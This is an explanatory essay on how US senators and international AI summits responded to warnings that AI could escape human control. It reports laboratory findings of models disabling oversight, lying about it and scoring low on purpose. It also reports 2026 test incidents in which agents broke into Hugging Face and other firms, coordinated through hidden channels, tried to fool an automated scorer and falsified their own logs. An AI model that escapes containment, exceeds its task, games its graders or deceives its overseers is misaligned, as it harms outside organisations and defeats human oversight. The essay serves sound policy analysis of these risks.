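# How national security officials and legislators have responded to warnings that AI could escape human control

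## What were officials warned about, and by whom?

Since 2023, researchers, heads of AI companies and campaigners have told governments that advanced artificial intelligence could come to operate outside human control, and some of them have warned that this could lead to human extinction. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, all raised the idea long before the technology existed, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research that world leaders requested at a summit in 2023. Ministers and legislators took up the issue after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and the public saw what large AI models could do. The US Senate heard the warning in 2023, and in November of that year governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss it among other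 dangers. Officials' responses have ranged from alarm to dismissal.

The warning is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, and especially frontier AI, the most capable of these models at a given time. More and more of these models work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Most of the worry is about agents, because they can take actions and not only answer questions.

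### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. One example would be a system that copies itself on to computers its developer cannot reach and keeps running there after the developer has tried to shut it down. A system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off does not qualify. The definition also excludes the slower process in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, which their report calls passive loss of control and treats separately.

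Misalignment is a tendency in an AI system to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Misalignment can also arise when developers reward a poor substitute for what they want. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. Misalignment does not require malice, and most of it comes nowhere near loss of control. But it makes loss of control more likely, because a system with an unintended goal may conceal its actions or resist shutdown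 to keep pursuing it.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose, such as when a criminal gang uses a model to break into a bank. The model does what its user wants. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since someone could instruct a system to escape its developer's control. But officials are used to thinking about enemies and criminals, and much of what they say about "AI risk" is about misuse alone.

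A separate demand, for human control of weapons, causes more confusion than any of these. Diplomats have discussed it in Geneva since 2014. Under this principle, a person should decide on the use of force. A drone that chooses and strikes a target without anyone's approval violates it, even if the drone works exactly as designed and its commander can recall it at any moment. An AI system could also escape human control without having a weapon, while running in a company's data centre. An official who promises to keep "a human in the loop" for military strikes has therefore not taken a position on loss of control.

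### Who carried the warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known version of the warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technique behind present-day AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did at least two office-holders: Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The statement does not specify how AI would cause extinction, so one signatory could have had in mind a system beyond anyone's control and another a terrorist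 with an engineered virus. Its brevity helped it attract so many signatories, and also let officials agree with it without committing themselves to any particular danger.

Hinton had left Google earlier that month so that he could speak freely about the risks. Bengio turned his own research towards safety and has chaired both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. Yann LeCun, who shared their prize, has consistently rejected the fear of extinction, so officials who looked to the founders of the field for guidance found them divided.

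Employees of AI companies also gave warnings. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that listed loss of control of autonomous AI systems among the dangers, and they asked the companies to let staff speak about them. Chief executives have a commercial interest in such warnings, because calling a product dangerous also advertises its power. Employees who resign give up that interest, but they may have a grievance and usually know only one company from the inside.

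### What the experts disagree about

Governments wanted firmer evidence than signed statements, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The experts disagree about three conditions, all of which would have to hold for humans to lose control.

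To escape human control, an AI system would need to be able to hide what it does, plan and act over long periods, and defeat attempts to stop it. By February 2026 researchers had seen rudimentary versions of these abilities in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Outside the laboratory, agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably get past the identity checks required to rent computing power.

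The system would also need to be inclined to use those abilities against its overseers. Present models sometimes behave in ways nobody intended, but Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether such behaviour would become more serious as models improve. Finally, people would have to deploy the system where it could do harm, with access to important infrastructure and permission to act on it, which depends as much on commercial and strategic pressure as on computer science.

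A sceptic therefore needs to deny only one of the conditions. Those who take the risk seriously reply that they need not think it probable, because a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe may deserve attention that a small chance of an ordinary accident does not. Much of the disagreement is about how large the chance has to be to deserve attention.

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) told policymakers that they would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent AI advances without a large body of scientific evidence. For example, after the report's 96 experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024 but before it was published in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio had until recently thought such a result was out of reach. The 2026 edition calls this problem the "evidence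 dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report recommends no policy, so ministers can cite it to support either acting quickly or waiting.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

### The test incidents of 2026

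Five months later, on 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and had reported the breach to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI announced that they were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards, and the agents had escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet.

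On 26 August, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a fuller account. The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models; Greenblatt came on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and many of these had been given test exercises that were impossible to solve. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They also found agents developing ways to falsify the records of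 their own actions. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and dates and could redact non-public information. The three investigators had six days on the company's premises, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. But they had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

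OpenAI's disclosure sent other companies back to their own records.

- **Anthropic**: Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst case the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed.
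- **Meta**: On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. According to CTV News, it blamed a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm running the test, which was also Anthropic's partner.
- **Google**: By early October Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, in a test that Irregular had also run, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded on his weblog.

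Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that gave the models internet access. OpenAI's agents instead escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

### Misalignment or careless testing?

Several specialists attributed the July breach to the people running the test. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, said that OpenAI had set an objective, relaxed the normal controls and underestimated how the model would reach it. He compared the model to a dog sent after a ball with the garden gate open. He also advised separating the technical evidence from the marketing, since the companies gain by showing how capable their models are. The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed OpenAI's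 "sloppiness" and relayed *Financial Times* reporting that the company had received warnings of a breakaway hacking incident and that its staff were unsurprised when one came. In an account published by Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack, similarly said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's own findings strongly support this view. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had run these tests without the protections it gives its public products. Its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. One internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those missed signals.

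Yet OpenAI also called the behaviour misaligned and described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating in the model most responsible. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task but went ahead anyway, while others declined to take part. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that a system carrying out its assigned task by means nobody wanted is what researchers had always meant by misalignment.

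Alexander is right under the definition of misalignment available to governments, which does not require malice. Buckley's observation that the models had developed no agenda of their own is therefore a reason not to call them "rogue", but they could still be misaligned. Newport wrote before the August reports, and the specialists in Live Science were commenting on the July disclosures. Falsified records and cooperation among hundreds of agents are harder to blame on a poorly sealed test. Newport could still reply that a properly sealed test would have prevented all of it, and he would probably be correct about July.

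Anthropic's cases are closer to his account. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false, and it judges the result nearer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Even so, its oldest model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. The newest did stop. Anthropic concedes that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) reports a slightly different version from Irregular, in which the models had permission to use the internet and exceeded the intended scope of the tests.

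The remedy is still disputed. Stronger, better-monitored containment could be enough if the fault lay in the testing, but it would only delay the problem if the fault lay in the training, because customers will want agents with access to real systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went much further in a personal essay. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the test-cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and that within another six months agents might be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her forecast assumes another jump as large as the last. Readers pressed her on how this would happen, and some asked why OpenAI had not simply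 unplugged the machines.

None of the incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI staff stopped the tests and locked away the model once they understood what was happening. Before that, for more than a week, nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew everything they did. OpenAI wrote of the "possibility of loss-of-control incidents" in the future. The February judgement that agents could not operate autonomously for sustained periods looks dated, since these agents kept joint projects going for days and handed work to one another. Newport quotes The Hill's description of Washington as "on high alert", and both Congress and the White House had to respond.

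### Mentioning, believing and acting

Officials' responses are easy to overrate unless one distinguishes between mentioning the risk, stating a belief in it, and making sacrifices to address it. Officials mention the risk when it appears in a speech, communiqué or letter over their name, which may reflect conviction, a speechwriter's draft or courtesy towards a host. They state a belief in it when they say, as their own view, that AI could escape human control and that this matters, preferably more than once and to audiences who would rather not hear it. They make sacrifices to address it when they act on it by, for example, giving up money, voting against their party, damaging good relations with an industry, or delaying a project they wanted to keep on schedule.

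In their forewords to the 2026 safety report, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it an essential tool for policymakers, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the next summit, praised its practical approaches to safety. Neither mentioned loss of control, although the report has a full chapter on it. But Narayan's government put some resources into the subject by supplying much of the report's secretariat through its AI Security Institute. A foreword of a few paragraphs is also weak evidence of what he thinks.

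Actions are the best evidence of the three, though they can also mislead. Altman's signature in 2023 required no sacrifice from OpenAI. After July 2026 the company paused part of its training and held back its largest planned run, which OpenAI says came at significant cost and delay to its research. But it had also just broken into another company's servers and had reasons besides fear of losing control. Motives can be mixed in government too. A legislator who votes to regulate frontier AI may be worried only about hackers, and an intelligence officer who thinks loss of control is likely may never be free to say so.

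## How did the US Senate receive the first warnings in 2023 and 2024?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Sam Altman testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for his criticism of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified. Altman suggested that the government might license and test the most capable models. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

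Senators compared AI to social media. Roll Call's *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that Blumenthal told his colleagues Congress should learn from its failure on social media and act soon on AI. Several of them repeated the point, and many of their questions concerned Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. The comparison gave senators a reason to act quickly, but it also directed their attention to disinformation, harm to children and unaccountable companies, because regulating social media had not required asking whether the software could escape its owner's control.

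### Altman's worst fear

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official transcript of the May hearing, records the exchange that came closest to the warning. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, said this was his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

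Altman answered by talking about jobs. He expected better ones to replace those that disappeared, and he described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a tool that people control and not a creature. Marcus then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman had never told the senators what was, and that they should find out. In response, Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He did not explain how that harm might come about. Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley began his questions.

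Blumenthal may have understood the warning and recast it as a fear already familiar to his constituents. Later in the hearing, he mentioned talking with Altman privately and said that the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated. Altman shares the responsibility, because he had two chances to explain how AI could threaten humanity's existence and did not do so either time.

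Altman was more specific with John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI to kill everyone, and to tell him in plain English what rules they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and a set of safety tests that a model would have to pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", which would be loss of control, or at least the ability it requires. Kennedy had asked about the danger from reckless people, and he did not take up the separate danger of a model escaping. He asked Altman to send him the information, then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules and whether he made a lot of money.

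Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, later asked which abilities should bring a model under the licensing rules. Altman named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents, but did not mention self-replication. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii agreed with him that AGI would need a licensing scheme, but she spoke of harms "through the use of AGI". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether a drone could select its own target. Altman said it could, but should not be allowed to. Graham was concerned with human control of weapons, not with AI escaping human control.

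Much of the rest of the hearing was about elections, copyright, privacy, children, local news and the power of large companies. In his second round, Hawley read out the harms he had been listing: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour and opinions, and degraded elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, but nobody answered because he went straight on to ask about a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A same-day summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) likewise listed intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs as the committee's concerns.

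The witnesses had done little to turn the discussion toward long-term risk. Marcus said near the end that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", but added that he did not think the technology was there yet. Altman thought it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but he also wanted senators to prepare for more capable systems.

### July 2023: witnesses who spoke about control

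Yoshua Bengio appeared at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The transcript is in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Russell gave the fullest account of why control might fail. He described the core problem as an AI system pursuing a fixed objective that its designers have specified wrongly, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His example was social media algorithms, which companies had trained to maximise clicks and which had learned to do so by manipulating users. Language models worried him more because they learn by imitating people and may absorb human goals in the process, and their makers cannot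 say what their objectives are. He asked for a compulsory kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into other computers. He also wanted the government to force unsafe systems off the market until their makers could show that the fault would not recur, which would give companies a strong financial reason to understand their products.

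Bengio warned of "loss of control of superhuman AIs" and distinguished misuse from misalignment. He now thought human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. He calculated, without showing how, that the right regulation and liability rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of 100. Because some risk would remain, he wanted several secure laboratories in different democracies to research defences, so that the world would not depend on a single country whose government might cease to be democratic.

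Amodei listed autonomous models that might threaten humanity as a long-term risk but spent his opening remarks on misuse. Anthropic had found that AI tools could already supply some of the specialised knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably, and he expected them to supply the rest within two or three years. He expected the risk from truly autonomous systems to come somewhat later. His main request, compulsory testing by outside experts, applied to both risks, but he warned that the science of testing was at a very early stage and that a regulator unable to measure the risk would be a rubber stamp.

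Blumenthal raised the subject of control repeatedly. In his opening statement he described people's fear of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and said that such a disaster could result from deliberate engineering or from mistakes. He later imagined an AI that decided "on its own" to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether there could be countermeasures against malicious people, mistakes by AI and "malign operation of AI itself". Then he asked whether the law should require what Microsoft called "safety brakes", a means of shutting a system down. He also asked what AutoGPT, an early program that set chatbots to work on the internet unsupervised, meant for such a rule. Amodei said that AutoGPT was not yet very effective but showed where the technology was heading. He supported the brakes because he thought that, at least once, a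 system would probably pass its tests and still turn out to be unsafe.

Four senators questioned witnesses at both hearings. Their subjects show how little the change of witnesses altered most of the questioning.

| Senator | 16 May 2023 | 25 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Accuracy labels, jobs, privacy, high-risk uses, self-aware AI | Elections, superhuman AI, shutdown mechanisms, reporting of failures, foreign rivals, open models |
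| Hawley (Republican) | Manipulation of voters, targeted advertising, a pause, the right to sue | Google's stake in Anthropic, Taiwan and chips, low pay in Kenya, personal data |
| Klobuchar (Democrat) | False voting information, local news | Election deepfakes, voice scams, researchers' access to platform data |
| Blackburn (Republican) | Musicians' copyright, privacy | Privacy, musicians' livelihoods |

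When Hawley talked about control in July, he meant corporate control. His "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three companies owned the technology and became governments unto themselves, while Russell asked whether even the owners would be in charge. At the end, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately, and all three repeated their proposals, including removing dangerous systems from the market.

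Blumenthal showed nearly all the interest in loss of control recorded in the July transcript. Observers who already worried about the subject saw more of it. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI catastrophe is common, said the hearing had focused "a surprising amount" on extinction. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI regulation, praised both witnesses and senators for discussing existential risk in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Blumenthal's press office, however, put election security first in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

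### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In early September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page legislative framework. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents, and the body could audit them. People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230 would not protect the companies. On 12 September the subcommittee discussed legislation with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and witnesses from Nvidia and Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*).

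The two senators deserve credit for proposing advance testing and incident reports, which could help prevent a loss of control, but their framework did not name that danger. At the July hearing, Blumenthal had first used the phrase "safety brakes" while asking about a model that spread like a virus. The framework used the phrase under consumer protection, where it covered telling people when AI was making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review. The framework remained an outline, and the senators did not turn its licensing system into a bill during that Congress.

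### Nine meetings behind closed doors

Meanwhile, in a separate process, the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, convened nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023 with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, along with trade union and civil rights leaders. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone present raised a hand, but senators learned little from this about which dangers the guests had in mind.

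The eighth forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, was among the sceptics. In his newsletter, he described giving GPT-4 a simulated command to start a nuclear war and telling it to cut carbon emissions, of which humans were the main cause. GPT-4 never used the command. Ng thanked the senators for a lively discussion but remained concerned that they might stifle innovation in the name of safety. His experiment was reassuring about one model's behaviour in one invented situation, but it could not show how a more capable model trained to pursue goals over long periods would behave.

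The public could read the forum participants' written statements, but reporters could not attend and no transcript exists. Hawley skipped the first forum, objecting that the Senate was taking private advice from the monopolists it ought to regulate. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also criticised letting billionaires address senators without public questions. Schumer argued that people speak more candidly without cameras. Perhaps they did, but the secrecy makes the forums almost useless as evidence of what senators understood. Nobody outside the room can tell, for example, whether a senator pressed Bengio on how an AI system would escape or changed his mind after hearing Ng.

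### The roadmap and the missing statute

The four organisers published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They proposed raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On long-term risk, they reported that participants in the eighth forum had differed substantially in how concerned they were about catastrophe. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy. The organisers thus treated AGI's risks as worth studying, but they committed nobody to a limit on AI development. A separate framework on extreme risks, which four senators released that spring, also produced no law.

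On 17 September 2024, with only a few months left in that Congress, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former insiders, including Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had worked on its technical staff (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders testified that nobody knew how to ensure that AGI would be safe and controlled.

The Congress that ended in January 2025 also passed no general law on deceptive election advertising or the misuse of personal data, both of which senators understood, so their weak grasp of loss of control does not explain the absence of a statute very well. Durbin had warned at the May hearing that the framers had designed the Senate to slow things down. Those who wanted action also disagreed about its form. Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wanted a new agency. Hawley expected any agency to fall under the industry's influence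 and preferred to let people sue, and Kennedy feared that colleagues who did not understand AI would regulate it anyway. When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman said that regulation might slow American companies and let China move ahead. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used existing powers to make developers report safety tests, also relieved some of the pressure on Congress.

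A better understanding of loss of control might still have mattered, because it would have given senators a reason to treat AI differently from the technologies they had already failed to regulate. Blumenthal saw that reason, but he could not move the Senate on his own, and Altman, his most useful witness, was losing interest in regulation. In May 2025, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Altman returned to the Senate with other technology executives and urged a hands-off approach.

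## What did governments agree about control at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a joint statement that created no legal obligations. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that controlling advanced AI could become a problem. Six months later, in Seoul, ministers described the problem much more precisely. The Paris and New Delhi statements do not mention it.

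### Bletchley's sentence on control

Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the summit's opening day (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters, 2023). Diplomats had evidently settled the wording before the ministers had talked much. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the declaration along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

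*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses control mainly in one sentence, in which governments accepted that frontier models could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed these risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for preventing "issues of control". The declaration mentions human oversight once, in a list of subjects that also includes privacy and bias, and does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

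The signatories agreed to less than this language may suggest. A conflict with human intent could mean a chatbot that ignores its instructions or an agent that nobody can shut down. The governments did not say whose intent they meant, so one official could take it to mean the user's and another the state's. They were also "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where officials usually worry about human attackers.

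The governments also promised little. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international bodies, to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. Each would build its own policies, which they recognised might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

These hedges help to explain why both the United States and China agreed to the declaration, although the wording does not show which phrases either government asked for. The United States could point to the passage on "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and China to the respect for national differences, the preference for existing forums and the paragraph on helping developing countries to build AI capacity. Neither had to accept inspections, a common test or a limit on training. The British *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023,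 Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a landmark agreement recognising a shared consensus on AI's opportunities and risks. The consensus on control was that the problem might exist and deserved study.

### What Seoul added

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued a short declaration that backed the new AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, and recognised the particular responsibility of developers. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the participants.

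The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission". They accepted the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents and gave "meaningful human oversight" as an example of a safeguard.

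The ministers' phrase "capability or propensity" separates what a system can do from what it is inclined to do. Elsewhere in the statement, they listed the setting in which people deploy a model among the things to consider when judging its risk. Capability, propensity and deployment setting are the three conditions that experts dispute, and 27 governments accepted a text that includes all of them. The ministers also put evasion of oversight in the same class of "severe risks" as help with chemical and biological weapons, but they wrote that such risks "could" arise and asked for more empirical data. Some of this caution was missing from The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), which listed "its ability to dodge human control" among AI's dangers.

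The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Agreed thresholds would have mattered more than another expression of concern, because governments would have had to decide what a developer must do if its model crossed one, for instance by becoming able to copy itself unaided.

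China is on neither Seoul list. Brazil and Ireland, which both agreed to the Bletchley text, are also missing from the ministers' list, so China's absence alone does not show that it objected to the paragraph on oversight.

### Paris drops the subject

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism. He announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. Euronews (2025) reported that France had made clear it was open for business.

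The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) on 11 February does not address control, alignment or human oversight, and it sets no thresholds. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", but gave more space to jobs, energy and unequal access. A note at the top of one copy, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so it does not cover human control of weapons either.

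People at the summit discussed loss of control, but away from the main stage. Caroli found it a particular focus of some side events. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a harsher account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He wrote that organisations presented company safety plans in hotels around the city, that discussion of the first *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room, and that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, complained that the promises made at Seoul had been ignored.

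China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The Canadian government's copy lists 60 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission, although Caroli counted 61. She reported that Washington disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain refused partly because it thought the statement neglected "harder questions around national security". Wildeford noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had agreed to the Bletchley text but not to the Paris statement.

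### Vance's speech

On the summit's last day, JD Vance, who had become US vice president three weeks earlier, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said conferences on new technology were often too self-conscious and too averse to risk.

Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that his government would avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and favour workers. Most of the speech developed these points (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He criticised the European Union's rules on online content and said that its privacy law imposed endless compliance costs on small firms, some of which had blocked European users. He wanted allies to build power stations and chip factories, and said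 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance also said that the loudest demands for rules very often came from companies that already led the market. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

Vance never addressed loss of control. He used the word "control" only once, to warn that powerful companies might use AI to control users' thoughts, which resembles Hawley's complaint at the Senate hearing in July 2023. The dangers he did recognise all involved people. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". He closed by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought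 in the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse but not the warning that Bengio and Russell had given the Senate, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

Vance did say that his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, noted that this acknowledged safety concerns more than a leaked draft of the summit statement had. He thought Vance might accept light rules that covered only the most extreme risks and that large companies had not shaped, though he conceded that he was partly inferring this.

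### The case for Vance and the replies

Vance had a better argument than his remark about hand-wringing suggests. The costs of regulation are certain and come early, while in February 2025 the harm from an AI escaping control was a prediction, and a year later Bengio and colleagues still did not think it imminent. A licence or an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one, which protects companies that are already ahead, as OpenAI was when Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023. If authoritarian governments do not hold back, restraint by democracies may only change who builds the most powerful systems.

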